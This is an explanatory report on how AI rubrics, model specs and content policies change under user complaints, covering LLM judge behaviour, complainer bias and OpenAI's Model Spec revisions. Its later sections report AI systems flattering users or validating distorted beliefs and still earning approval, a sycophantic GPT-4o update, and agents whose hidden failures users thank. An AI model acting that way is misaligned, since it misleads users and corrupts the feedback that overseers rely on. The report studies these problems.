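# How Written Evaluation Criteria Change Under User Complaints: Convergence, Drift and Capture

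## Written criteria and how complaints change them

Chatbot developers and social platforms both rely on written criteria, which tell people or machines how to judge an output or a post. These include scoring rubrics, grading guidelines, AI developers' constitutions and model specs, and platforms' content policies. Few of these texts stay unchanged for long. Users object to a judgment, or to the behaviour that the judgments encourage, someone revises the text, and later judgments follow the new wording. Over many revisions, the wording may settle, drift, swing back and forth, or come to favour whoever complained most effectively.

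Nobody has followed an AI rubric through years of complaint-driven edits and checked it against an independent standard. Researchers have measured parts of the process, chiefly how language models apply rules and what happens when someone rewords those rules. Claims about the whole process are inferences from these partial studies and from the longer records of courts, regulators and platforms.

### Three kinds of text and what their verdicts do

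A rubric is a list of criteria, sometimes weighted, for scoring an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that grade a quality by degree from "atomic" rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses atomic rubrics. A criterion in HealthBench's style might be "Tells the user to call emergency services", worth 8 points.

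*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains how the scoring works. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive points and limited to the range 0 to 1. Suppose the rubric also contains "Asks how long the pain has lasted" (+4) and "Recommends a dose without asking the patient's age" (−6). An answer that meets only the emergency item scores 8/12, or 0.67. If the judge decides that the answer also recommended a dose, the score drops to 2/12, or 0.17, so one contested verdict can determine which of two models scores higher.

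A constitution or model spec sets out how a developer wants its AI model to behave, and is used in training and evaluation. Anthropic's original constitution was a list of short principles, one of which favoured the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how such principles are used in training. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a judge model picks the one that better fits a randomly drawn principle, and reinforcement learning on those picks makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long explanatory document, which Claude uses to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

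Content policies govern what users may post on a platform. A typical rule might be "Do not post another person's home address without their consent." A moderator or a classifier that finds a violation removes the post. A user whose post is removed knows that a rule exists and can dispute it, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner has usually never seen the criterion behind it.

### How a judge applies the text

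An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs according to written criteria, which go into its prompt along with the material to judge. One judge prompt in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) contains a question (does this response violate any rule?), the permitted answers ("yes", "no" or "unsure"), the rules, the user's message and the chatbot's reply.

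Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, prefer a separate request for each criterion, so that a good impression on one does not influence the judgment of the next. Their judge answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and gives a reason in a sentence or two. This takes many requests. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports grading 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria this way.

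The procedure doesn't specify what the words in the criteria mean. He et al. had five models judge the same conversations against the same 56 rules, paraphrased from Claude's earlier constitution. On 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%. Some of this disagreement arises because rules can be read narrowly or broadly. For example, "minimize harm" can cover only physical injury or also hurt feelings, and a model may switch between the readings unpredictably. When the researchers told all the judges which reading to adopt, disagreement on the five contested rules they tested generally fell, though not with every reading.

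Graded criteria also raise the problem of where to set the threshold for passing. Rao and Callison-Burch compared a judge's verdicts with reference labels on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, the judge matched the label 87% of the time. On four graded criteria, including helpfulness and naturalness, it matched exactly in only 38 to 58% of cases but came within one step in 85 to 93%. This is one small dataset with a single yes-or-no criterion, but warmth is also a matter of degree, and judges who rank replies in much the same order can disagree about which ones pass.

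A single judge model can also reach different verdicts on the same conversation, depending on how many rules it is given. Liao and colleagues ran six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on model behaviour. They gave each judge each rule alone and then with the full set. In one conversation, a tired parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the reply gave doses and a personal recommendation. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violations when given all 57 rules. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly for 65 to 79% of rules, almost always towards leniency. "Be warm" was among the rules with large shifts.

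A criterion's text and its application can change independently. A developer can probably loosen how "be warm" is applied just by adding rules elsewhere in the document. Liao and colleagues did not test additions to a live guideline, but they found that whole-document and rule-by-rule verdicts disagreed more often as the number of rules grew, from roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with 57.

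Verdicts can change because the text of the criteria changed or because judges apply it differently. If the same judge grades the same cases under the old and new text, any difference beyond the judge's ordinary noise comes from the text. If the old and new judges grade the same cases under one text, the difference comes from the application. Nobody can restore human graders to an earlier state, so a platform that relies on them has to store their verdicts on a fixed batch of cases and quietly return the batch to the queue later. A company that edits its guideline and replaces its judge model in the same week without these checks will not know which change altered the verdicts.

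### The revision loop

A complaint is unprompted negative feedback from a user, anything from a thumbs-down to a formal objection. Answers to a survey are public input instead, since there the developer chose the questions and usually the respondents. The revision loop is the repeated sequence of output, complaint, edit, application of the edited criteria, and new output. Take a chatbot whose guidelines contain the criterion "be warm":

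1. Output: a user mentions failing a driving test, and the bot replies with four tips for the next attempt.
2. Complaint: the user presses thumbs-down and types "cold".
3. Edit: the developer's staff add a sentence to the guideline, "Acknowledge the user's feelings before giving advice."
4. Application: an LLM judge grades replies under the longer guideline, and the developer trains the model on the verdicts.
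5. New output: the bot now opens with two lines of sympathy, even for a user who only wanted the rebooking fee. That user types "fawning", and the loop starts again.

Neither user is wrong, and OpenAI (2025) guards against both faults in the October version of its Model Spec. Under the spec, the assistant should show "frank, genuine friendliness, rather than veering saccharine or lapsing into therapy speak", and OpenAI marks one sample reply as a violation for its lecturing tone and another for hyperbole. Amanda Askell of Anthropic described a similar balance in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), one that allows hard truths but not harshness.

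A user who types "cold" hasn't specified an edit, so somebody has to translate the complaint into one, and much can go wrong in the process. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes a careful way to do this for a medical rubric. Physicians mark each criterion keep, edit, delete or unsure, and if a physician leaves a comment without finished wording, the author drafts the wording and the physician confirms it. The user who typed "cold" doesn't get to check the edit, even though it may address the wrong problem. The user may have been happy with four tips and disliked only a brusque first line.

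The guideline may not be at fault. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists several reasons why a model departs from the document, including training that lags behind the latest text or generalises in unintended ways. If the cold reply had such a cause, the editors added the new sentence about feelings to a guideline that was already right. Once training catches up, the bot may overshoot, so even sensible editors can produce a swing.

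### Telling the outcomes apart

Several of the tests below check the criteria against reference judgments, which are human or expert verdicts on a set of cases. Held-out cases have reference judgments, but nobody used them in writing or choosing the edits. A fixed batch is a set of cases that judges grade again after every edit.

| Outcome | Definition | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Edits become smaller and verdicts stop changing | Edit size and the share of changed verdicts on a fixed batch both fall towards zero and stay there |
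| Drift | A lasting movement of the criteria, or of how judges apply them, that no one decided on | Verdicts on the fixed batch keep moving one way, and no recorded decision accounts for it |
| Oscillation | Successive edits reverse one another | Deleted wording returns; verdicts flip and then flip back |
| Capture | Movement of the criteria towards one group's preferences, and away from those the criteria should serve, because that group controls the complaints or the editing | Agreement with the group's verdicts rises, agreement with the intended beneficiaries' verdicts falls, and records show the group's hold on complaints or edits |
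| Overfitting | Edits improve verdicts on the cases that prompted them but not on held-out cases | Agreement with reference judgments rises on the prompting cases and stays flat or falls on held-out ones |

Edit size is a weak measure by itself. Changing "may" to "must" can reverse a large share of verdicts, while a two-page rewrite for clarity might reverse none. Few revisions can also mean that users have given up complaining or that staff have stopped reading the complaints, so evidence for convergence should include a steady flow of complaints that someone still considers.

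Criteria can drift even when every change is on record. Twenty editors in turn might each approve a little more warmth without anyone deciding that the bot should gush. Drift in how the criteria are applied doesn't show in the text. The narrower term "criteria drift" refers to the experimental finding that graders change their criteria because of the outputs they grade.

Noise makes oscillation hard to identify. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had judges score the same items repeatedly under the same rubric, and run-to-run disagreement ranged from near zero for one judge to 0.246 for another on news summaries. The noisier judge's verdicts will flip and flip back even when no one edits the rubric. To count as a reversal, a change in verdicts has to exceed the disagreement between repeated runs under one text.

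Capture is the hardest of these to establish because a group that gets the criteria changed may be right. If editors restrict jokes after bereaved users object, and most other users agree with the result, the criteria have improved. Testing for capture therefore requires separate reference judgments from the complaining group and the wider public, rather than a single averaged label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooling human labels when raters disagree often makes LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans.

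A criterion is overfitted when it fixes little beyond the case that prompted it. For example, "If the user has failed a driving test, express sympathy first" doesn't help a user who has lost a job. Detecting overfitting depends on testing edits on cases that weren't used to develop them. Han and Kim used 20% of their material to develop edits and 80% to evaluate them, and split it by article or conversation so that no source text appeared in both sets.

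Their main result is that rewriting criteria can make judges agree more with one another without detectably changing their agreement with experts. They took existing rubrics for news summaries, medical conversations and general chat, found the clauses on which five LLM judges disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those clauses without seeing any human labels. On the news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose by 0.069, from 0.577, on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses produced little of that gain. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the researchers had set in advance.

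This was one round of edits, prompted by disagreement among judges rather than by complaints. But it shows that judges can agree more with each other under a clearer text without agreeing more with the people whose judgment the text should capture. Measuring only the agreement among judges would have suggested that the edits had worked.

The size of the remaining gap seems to depend on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five LLM judges with three human raters. On a rubric with verifiable answers, agreement between judges and humans was 88% as high as agreement among the humans, but on two subjective rubrics it was only 58% and 66% as high. "Be warm" is also subjective. Human raters may want different things from it, and choosing whose verdicts count as the reference is part of deciding where the criterion should end up.

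The outcomes can also occur together. If the users who enjoy effusive replies file most of the complaints and the editors revise the guideline to satisfy them, the complaints may stop, and the revisions with them. The guideline would then have both converged and been captured, but the revision history alone would suggest success. Verdicts can also drift after the text has settled, for example if the company moves to a new judge model that reads "warm" more broadly. A text can even oscillate and drift at once, if each change towards warmth is slightly larger than the change back.

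## Who complains and what complaints leave out

The user who failed a driving test typed "cold" only after noticing a fault, supposing that somebody might read the comment, and making the effort to write it. Other users who disliked the same reply probably said nothing or switched to another chatbot. The staff who edit the guideline don't hear from these users, who may want different things from those who complain.

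In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a product or an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or speak up in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes voice more likely. Chatbot users can exit in seconds by opening a rival's app, so one would expect complaints to come mostly from people who intend to stay. A developer can count the users who leave, but few explain why.

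Complaining also takes time: a second for a thumbs-down, a few minutes for a useful written comment, and sometimes an evening for a formal appeal. Only the complainer spends that time, though everyone benefits if the criterion improves. People therefore tend to complain when they are angry, have time to spare or know where to click, and some do it only to vent. Satisfied users have even less reason to write, since hardly anyone thinks to ask for a guideline to stay as it is. Even if 95% of users liked getting four tips straight away, the editors could still hear only from those who found it "cold".

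### How 2% of users can send two-thirds of the complaints

A group's share of all complaints depends on its size and its complaint rate, meaning the average number of complaints per member over some period:

share of group g = (n_g × r_g) / Σ_h (n_h × r_h)

Here n is the number of users in a group, r is the group's complaint rate, and the sum runs over all groups. Take a chatbot with 1,000,000 users, 2% of whom complain far more readily than the rest:

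| Group | Users | Complaint rate | Complaints | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 67% |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 0.1% | 980 | 33% |

A 2% group's share of complaints depends only on the ratio between its complaint rate and everyone else's. If a bigger feedback button made everyone ten times as likely to complain, the developer would receive 29,800 complaints and the group would still send 67% of them, so the extra feedback wouldn't make the sample more representative. The ratio here is 100, but the group would send half of all complaints even at a ratio of 49.

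The complaint rate combines how often members of a group encounter a fault with how likely they are to report it. Suppose the small group consists of blind users whose screen readers have trouble reading the chatbot's tables. They may complain 100 times as often because they encounter the fault 100 times as often, and the editors should listen to them. If the group instead consists of people who dislike small talk and enjoy complaining about it, the same number of complaints gives the editors much less reason to change the guideline for everyone.

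### Complaints about aircraft noise

Airports publish unusually detailed complaint counts, some of them by household. The Maryland Aviation Administration's *Annual Operations and Noise Report Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists 119,630 complaints, mostly about Baltimore/Washington airport, from 529 households. One person sent 29,039 complaints, or about 80 a day, and the ten most active complainants sent 77% of the total. Software accounts for some of this concentration, since 79% of the complaints came through Airnoise.io, a third-party service that only 134 people used.

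At Minneapolis–St. Paul, the ten most active households sent 46% of the 182,657 complaints in 2025, according to the Metropolitan Airports Commission's *2025 Annual MSP Complaint Data Report* (2026). When so few people send so many complaints, annual totals can change sharply for reasons that have little to do with the wider public. Complaints from the suburb of St. Louis Park fell from 54,941 in 2024 to 1,943 in 2025, even though the number of households complaining there rose from 33 to 37. Presumably one or two prolific complainers stopped. In the city of Saint Paul, the number of complaining households rose from 47 to 197, but the city still wasn't among the top ten by number of complaints.

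In *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, Dourado and Russell (2016) collected complaint figures from nine US airports. A single home sent 78% of the complaints about Reagan National in 2015, and one person living 30 miles from Denver's airport sent 73% of the complaints there. Dourado and Russell, who wrote for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, worry that such frequent complainers have made federal noise standards too strict. Their evidence is thin. They point out that the standards have only ever become stricter, which they themselves call circumstantial evidence.

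An office can also decline to act on most of the complaints it receives. The Aircraft Noise Ombudsman's *October-December 2025 Quarterly Report* counts 4,128 complaints in Australia, 3,219 of them from one complainant. The ombudsman classed all but 51 complaints, or 99% of the total, as non-actionable.

Complaints are also a poor guide to where the noise is worst. Around Baltimore/Washington airport, 78% of complainants lived where aircraft noise averaged below 55 decibels over the year, on a scale that counts night flights more heavily. Nobody complained from the zone above 65 decibels, the level at which homes may qualify for federally funded measures such as sound insulation. But the Maryland Aviation Administration doesn't say how many people live in each zone, and a yearly average can miss what upsets people, such as a new flight path over a quiet suburb.

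A fall in complaints is just as hard to interpret. The City of Phoenix Aviation Department's *2025 Annual Noise Report* shows that complaints about Sky Harbor airport fell from 60,922 in 2019 to 5,427 in 2025, and complaining households from 408 to 94, while flights rose by 11%. The planes may have become quieter, or residents may have got used to the noise or given up on the hotline.

The exact percentages probably don't carry over to chatbots. Moving house is much harder than switching apps, and people under a flight path have a new reason to complain every few minutes. But chatbot users also differ greatly in how much they use the product and how much they care, and giving a thumbs-down takes even less effort than filing a noise complaint.

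### What ChatGPT users report

Comparable counts for chatbots are hard to find. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, had no access to ChatGPT's feedback records, so they surveyed users. In May 2023 they recruited 526 people through social media, AI forums and Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys. Of these, 76% had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had rated a regenerated answer, and 29% had written a comment. The researchers sought people who had given feedback, so the percentages don't show how common feedback is among all users.

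The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to improve the product. Cooper and Zafiroglu gave each motive one point for every respondent who ticked it and two more for every respondent who named it as their main one. "To contribute to AI development" scored 159, comments on a particular use 94, technical problems 74 and new features 73. Social or ethical concerns scored 32, about 7% of the points. Daily users were more likely than others to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write a comment, but both associations were weak.

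Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the design of the feedback features for the narrow focus. Users comment alone, on one reply at a time, and rarely hear back; only 11% of those who had written comments reported any follow-up. Their explanation is plausible, but the survey can't establish it because it didn't compare interfaces. The comment window had checkboxes modelled on the aims "helpful, honest, and harmless", so users had a place to report harm, but perhaps few of them had met a harmful reply.

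This kind of feedback would miss some harms however well a company designed the feedback window, because only someone who has prompted ChatGPT can rate its answer. If a manager asks a chatbot to rank job applicants and it marks one down for a foreign-sounding name, the applicant can't rate the answer, and the manager may be content with it.

Among the 78 survey respondents who had not used any of the feedback features, 27 didn't know they existed, 21 lacked time or interest, and 17 were satisfied. Only one was dissatisfied but thought feedback would be useless. The survey was unlikely to reach many such people, so this seems to be only weak evidence that they are rare. Most respondents used ChatGPT at least weekly, over three-quarters were under 35, and people who had tried it and left were unlikely to answer.

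### Information that LLM judges miss

Users who complain can be unrepresentative and still be right about the reply they received. Researchers disagree about how useful their feedback is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, called it a noisy learning signal. They had a model write new answers with and without the user's feedback, and the answers written without it scored higher on an automatic scorer.

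Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the scoring is at fault. They took good answers to 500 hard questions, mainly in software, mathematics and logic, and had a model add four kinds of error, such as swapping a key name or reversing a condition, to produce 2,000 faulty answers. A larger and a smaller model then tried to improve each answer, once unaided and once with simulated feedback that explained the fix. They also ran the comparison on 1,000 real conversations in which users had objected to something.

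| Material | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Larger | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors | Smaller | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then took the cases in which only the answer written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked an LLM judge, which did not see the feedback, to choose the better of the two answers. For the larger model, the judge chose the correct answer in 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real errors. For the smaller model, the figures were 81% and 54%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to overlook errors that a similarly capable model can't fix alone, and they found signs that it favours changes of style. A company that tests its complaint-driven edits only with an LLM judge could therefore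 reject good ones.

Vague complaints helped less. In a smaller test with planted errors, the models were told only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly the information a thumbs-down gives. The success rate rose from 86% to 90% for the larger model and from 49% to 60% for the smaller one. Written explanations help much more, but far fewer people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey had given them.

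The results on planted errors are more convincing than those on real conversations. For the real conversations, another LLM judged whether each new answer had addressed the user's feedback, which clearly favors answers written with that feedback in view. That LLM also agreed poorly with human annotators on the real conversations, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Planted errors also have a correct fix, unlike complaints such as "cold".

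Before the experiment, the researchers had a model discard feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone who asks the same question, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Only 48% of the feedback remained. The rest may have been reasonable for the users who gave it, but it would have been a poor basis for a general rule.

### When users thank a model for failing

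Users' reactions can do damage when a system learns from them unsupervised. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulated "lives" of small language models, some a year long. In most of them, the model attempted 30 purchases each day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to every attempt. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and Kongsilp varied who the judge was.

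When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from about 13 to 63 out of 100 within two weeks. Models that judged their own work improved for about a week and then declined, to an average of 27 by day 14. Kongsilp also built a separate judge that was given only the user's request and reaction, and its success depended on how it handled politeness. One version counted remarks like "thank you so much for trying" as approval. In three of that version's five runs, the model's score collapsed to between 0 and 3 after it trained on one to three of these misclassified failures on the first night.

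The next version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and learned only from attempts where they had. Four of its five lives reached 53 to 60 by day 14. But clear approval was rare, so these models learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about twenty with the all-knowing judge, and by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why. Learning from so few attempts may be one reason, although some earlier lives had held their gains for two weeks on even fewer.

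In a second set of simulations, the model was a customer service agent, and customers couldn't see whether it had correctly changed their booking or order. The judge interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks completed by the larger of two models fell from 23% to 4%. Training on failed conversations may account for only part of that drop, because the share also fell, to 13%, for models trained on true outcomes.

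Kongsilp used very small models and simulated users, and ran only three to five lives for most conditions. The shopping models mainly learned to complete a purchase at all, a cruder skill than judging tone. The customer-service result depends less on such details, because users can't report a failure they can't see, however carefully a company reads its feedback.

Real users also approve of replies that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which Claude could have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by validating a conspiracy theory or scripting a break-up message. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Users very rarely showed signs of acting on a distorted belief, but most of those who did expressed continued belief rather than regret, and some thanked Claude. Ratings alone would have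 misled a developer here, much as they did before OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025.

### Corrections and their limits

The easiest correction is to count people instead of messages. In the Maryland figures, legislative District 9 leads with 41,474 complaints, but they came from 30 people. District 31 had 131 complainants but fewer than half as many complaints as District 9. District 10 had 113 complainants who sent 623 complaints, so it barely shows up in a ranking by messages.

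Counting people instead of complaints removes only the effect of repetition. In the example of the million users, all 2,980 complaints may come from different people, so the small group would still account for 67%. Counting people also discards information about severity, since someone who complains every day may be suffering every day. Nor does it prevent an organised campaign from distorting the count, because thousands of people can complain once each.

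A developer that knows which group each complainer belongs to can reweight the complaints to match the groups' true sizes. Suppose that 70% of the small group's complaints include "cold", but only 20% of everyone else's do. In the raw pile, "cold" appears in 54% of complaints. Weighting each group by its size gives 0.02 × 70% + 0.98 × 20%, or 21%. Reweighting adds noise, because each complaint from the larger group now represents 1,000 users, and a handful of odd ones can shift the result. The method also assumes that complainers resemble the silent members of their own group, which is doubtful given all the reasons people stay silent.

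Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested a more elaborate version. They grouped conversations by topic, simulated users who click more readily when dissatisfied, and tried to recover the true share of satisfactory answers, with GPT-4's ratings standing in for the truth. A plain average of the thumbs ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best model was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough prior knowledge of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without that knowledge, its error was 22 to 33 points, hardly better than the plain average.

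Suppose 10,000 conversations on one topic produce 90 thumbs-down and 10 thumbs-up. Perhaps 80% of the answers were good, and users rated 0.125% of the good ones and 4.5% of the bad ones. Or perhaps only half were good, and the rates were 0.2% and 1.8%. Both cases fit the counts exactly. Morandi and Viswanathan believe that operators can get the necessary knowledge from the feedback channel itself, but these counts don't determine which case is true. Somebody would have to find out what the silent users thought.

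A direct way to hear from users who don't complain is to pick conversations at random and ask the user for a rating. Strictly speaking, the answers are public input rather than complaints. Random prompts reach satisfied users who would never have volunteered an opinion, and they provide the response rates that reweighting methods lack. But many users will dismiss the prompt, and those who answer are still a self-selected group, though probably a less extreme one. The prompt also can't reach people who have left or never used the product, and a customer who doesn't know that a booking failed will still rate the conversation highly.

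Random prompts are also likely to miss rare faults. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, then 10,000 random prompts have only about a one-in-ten chance of including a single case. An unsolicited complaint from someone who received the advice is much more likely to bring it to the developer's attention.

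## How AI companies turn feedback into edits

When a complaint arrives, the developer has to decide whether the written criteria are at fault and, if so, which words to change. Most of what outsiders know about that decision comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI has described its procedure at some length and Anthropic more briefly, and there is little to compare their accounts with. In November 2026, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) still found little independent guidance on writing model specs.

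### Who can change the Model Spec

OpenAI said in March 2026 that most updates to its Model Spec start from one of four inputs. Members of the public point out confusing passages, edge cases or bad behaviour. Staff notice problems during development and testing, such as a passage that two reasonable readers would apply differently. The other two inputs are changes to higher-level safety or behaviour policies, which the Spec has to follow, and releases that the existing text doesn't cover, such as an agent that acts on a user's behalf. Only public feedback starts outside the company, and OpenAI gives no figures for how many edits it leads to.

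Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and many more from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other teams have given input. Users can fill in a feedback form or publish a critique, but they have no part in the approval. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, so editors probably give extra attention to complaints that could become news stories.

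OpenAI also usually aims to limit the text to behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present, meaning what its models already do or what it has concrete plans to implement soon. This keeps the document realistic, but it favours complaints that engineers know how to fix. A user may be right that a chatbot should be better at recognising sarcasm, but a sentence requiring it might still have to wait until the company had a plan to implement it.

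OpenAI can also edit the Spec to match the model's behaviour. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Either fix can be right, since the model's behaviour may turn out to be better than what the Spec prescribes. But both raise measured compliance, so a rising score doesn't show whether the model or the Spec changed.

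*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures its models' compliance with the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe picked out 225 clauses that matter for behaviour and prepared 596 short test conversations, each with a brief rubric for what counts as compliance. An LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It scores each reply five times, and a median of 6 or 7 is a pass. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe see real improvement but attribute some of the rise to changes in the Spec after OpenAI had trained the older models. Grading the same replies under an older version of the Spec would show how much of the rise came from those changes.

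In theory, they write, the judge should need only the Spec, but in practice adding rubrics made its verdicts more accurate. Presumably the Spec's wording leaves some of these cases open, or the judge has trouble applying it, even when the authors know which answer they intended.

OpenAI wants to revise the Spec "without turning into an unstable moving target", though it doesn't say how much change would be too much. It argues that publishing the rules restrains change, because any change then has to be explicit. But publication restrains changes to the wording much more than changes to the models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no Spec update between 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. In those eight months the company adjusted the tone or style of ChatGPT's replies at least five times, and said that one change, in March, directly reflected user feedback. The user who typed "cold" could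 therefore have helped to change the model without any change to the Spec.

### Asking people who had not complained

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI tried a different way of finding out what people want, by recruiting about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and asking them. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. They didn't read the Spec. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the ideal answer, and ranked four candidate responses to each. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to represent different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants also explained their rankings, scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own rubric items.

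To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the Spec and ranks the same four responses. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Four responses form six pairs, so if OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a typical participant disagreed with the ranker on about one pair per prompt, and a random ranking would have scored 50%. The 80% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which participants agreed with one another, since no single ranking can match all participants when their preferences differ.

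Agreement was high on expressing uncertainty, not overstepping, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements were about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The ranker is an imperfect stand-in for the Spec. OpenAI gives the example of the statement that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could interpret differently, producing different rankings. The company adds that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influences how it interprets the text. If so, some of the 80% may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

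OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into edits. In the automated loop, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, then drafted changes to the Spec. The ranker ranked the responses again under each draft, and the loop selected the drafts that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. One version of the loop gave the drafting model large batches of conversations to find broad patterns, while another gave it one conversation at a time to examine subtler issues. The proposals overlapped substantially.

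In the human-first loop, a researcher reviewed the participants' preferences as a whole and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether each of the participants' written explanations supported, refuted or had no bearing on the intent behind a change. The researcher caught things that the automated loop missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would value attention to an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But this loop becomes impractical as the number of participants grows, and the proposal stage already required hundreds of thousands of response rankings.

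The loops are also prone to different mistakes. The automated loop can select wording that happens to suit one ranker, and OpenAI warns that the loop's results may change with the underlying model. The human-first loop checks changes less strictly, because an explanation can support the intent of a change even when its wording goes too far.

Under both methods, participants ranked responses and OpenAI derived sentences from the rankings. Participants never reviewed the final wording, so nobody checked whether it expressed what they had meant. OpenAI acknowledges this and says that getting the ground truth would require asking people directly about the proposed change and its effects on the model. The physicians who corrected EvidenceAgentBench's medical rubric, by contrast, confirmed the wording drafted from their comments. Doing the same with 1,000 people would take more work, but a short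 follow-up survey of about 100 seems feasible.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it set aside

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. Clarifications were for cases where participants wanted something that already fitted the Spec's principles but the wording was ambiguous. The second kind would have overturned one of those principles. The company was less willing to change rules with higher authority, especially rules that users and developers can't override. According to a summary on the website LLMBase, one adopted change clarified what political discussion the Spec permits.

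OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. Participants showed substantial support for more tailored political content, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. They also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI deferred until it had done more research and product development. The Verge had already reported in February 2025 that users were asking for a "grown-up mode".

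The refusal on political content was based on the effects of such content at scale, which the study hadn't asked about. A participant who ranks four versions of a campaign message is judging one message, and may have no view on how a million of them would affect an election. OpenAI makes much the same point about its own data, and it's a decent reason not to treat the rankings as a vote. The reviewers also considered product changes already under way, safety policy and practical constraints on deployment. In effect, the participants' preferences could produce an edit only where OpenAI's staff had no strong objection. This record doesn't refute the suspicion that the company takes public advice only when it is convenient, though OpenAI's reasons are specific enough to argue with.

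### The Model Spec since 2024

OpenAI published the first version in May 2024. By The Verge's count it ran to about 10 pages, and the second version, from February 2025, to 63. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post on the revision, described the longer text as essentially three specifications: a structure for deciding whose instructions prevail, a set of rules for safety and another for performance. The main updates that OpenAI has announced are these:

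| Version | Main changes | Feedback OpenAI credited |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version | – |
| February 2025 | Endorsed "intellectual freedom"; aimed to cover every reason for refusing a request | Feedback on the first version; pilot studies with about 1,000 people |
| September 2025 | Created a top "root" level of authority; added principles for agents; expanded guidance on default personality | The collective alignment study, for several improvements |
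| October 2025 | Extended self-harm guidance to delusions and mania; added a section on users' real-world ties | None in the release note |
| December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 | None in the release note |
| August 2026 | Clarified how to handle false premises and relational interactions with teenagers; added a section on capabilities and limits; removed guidance for older models | None in the release note |
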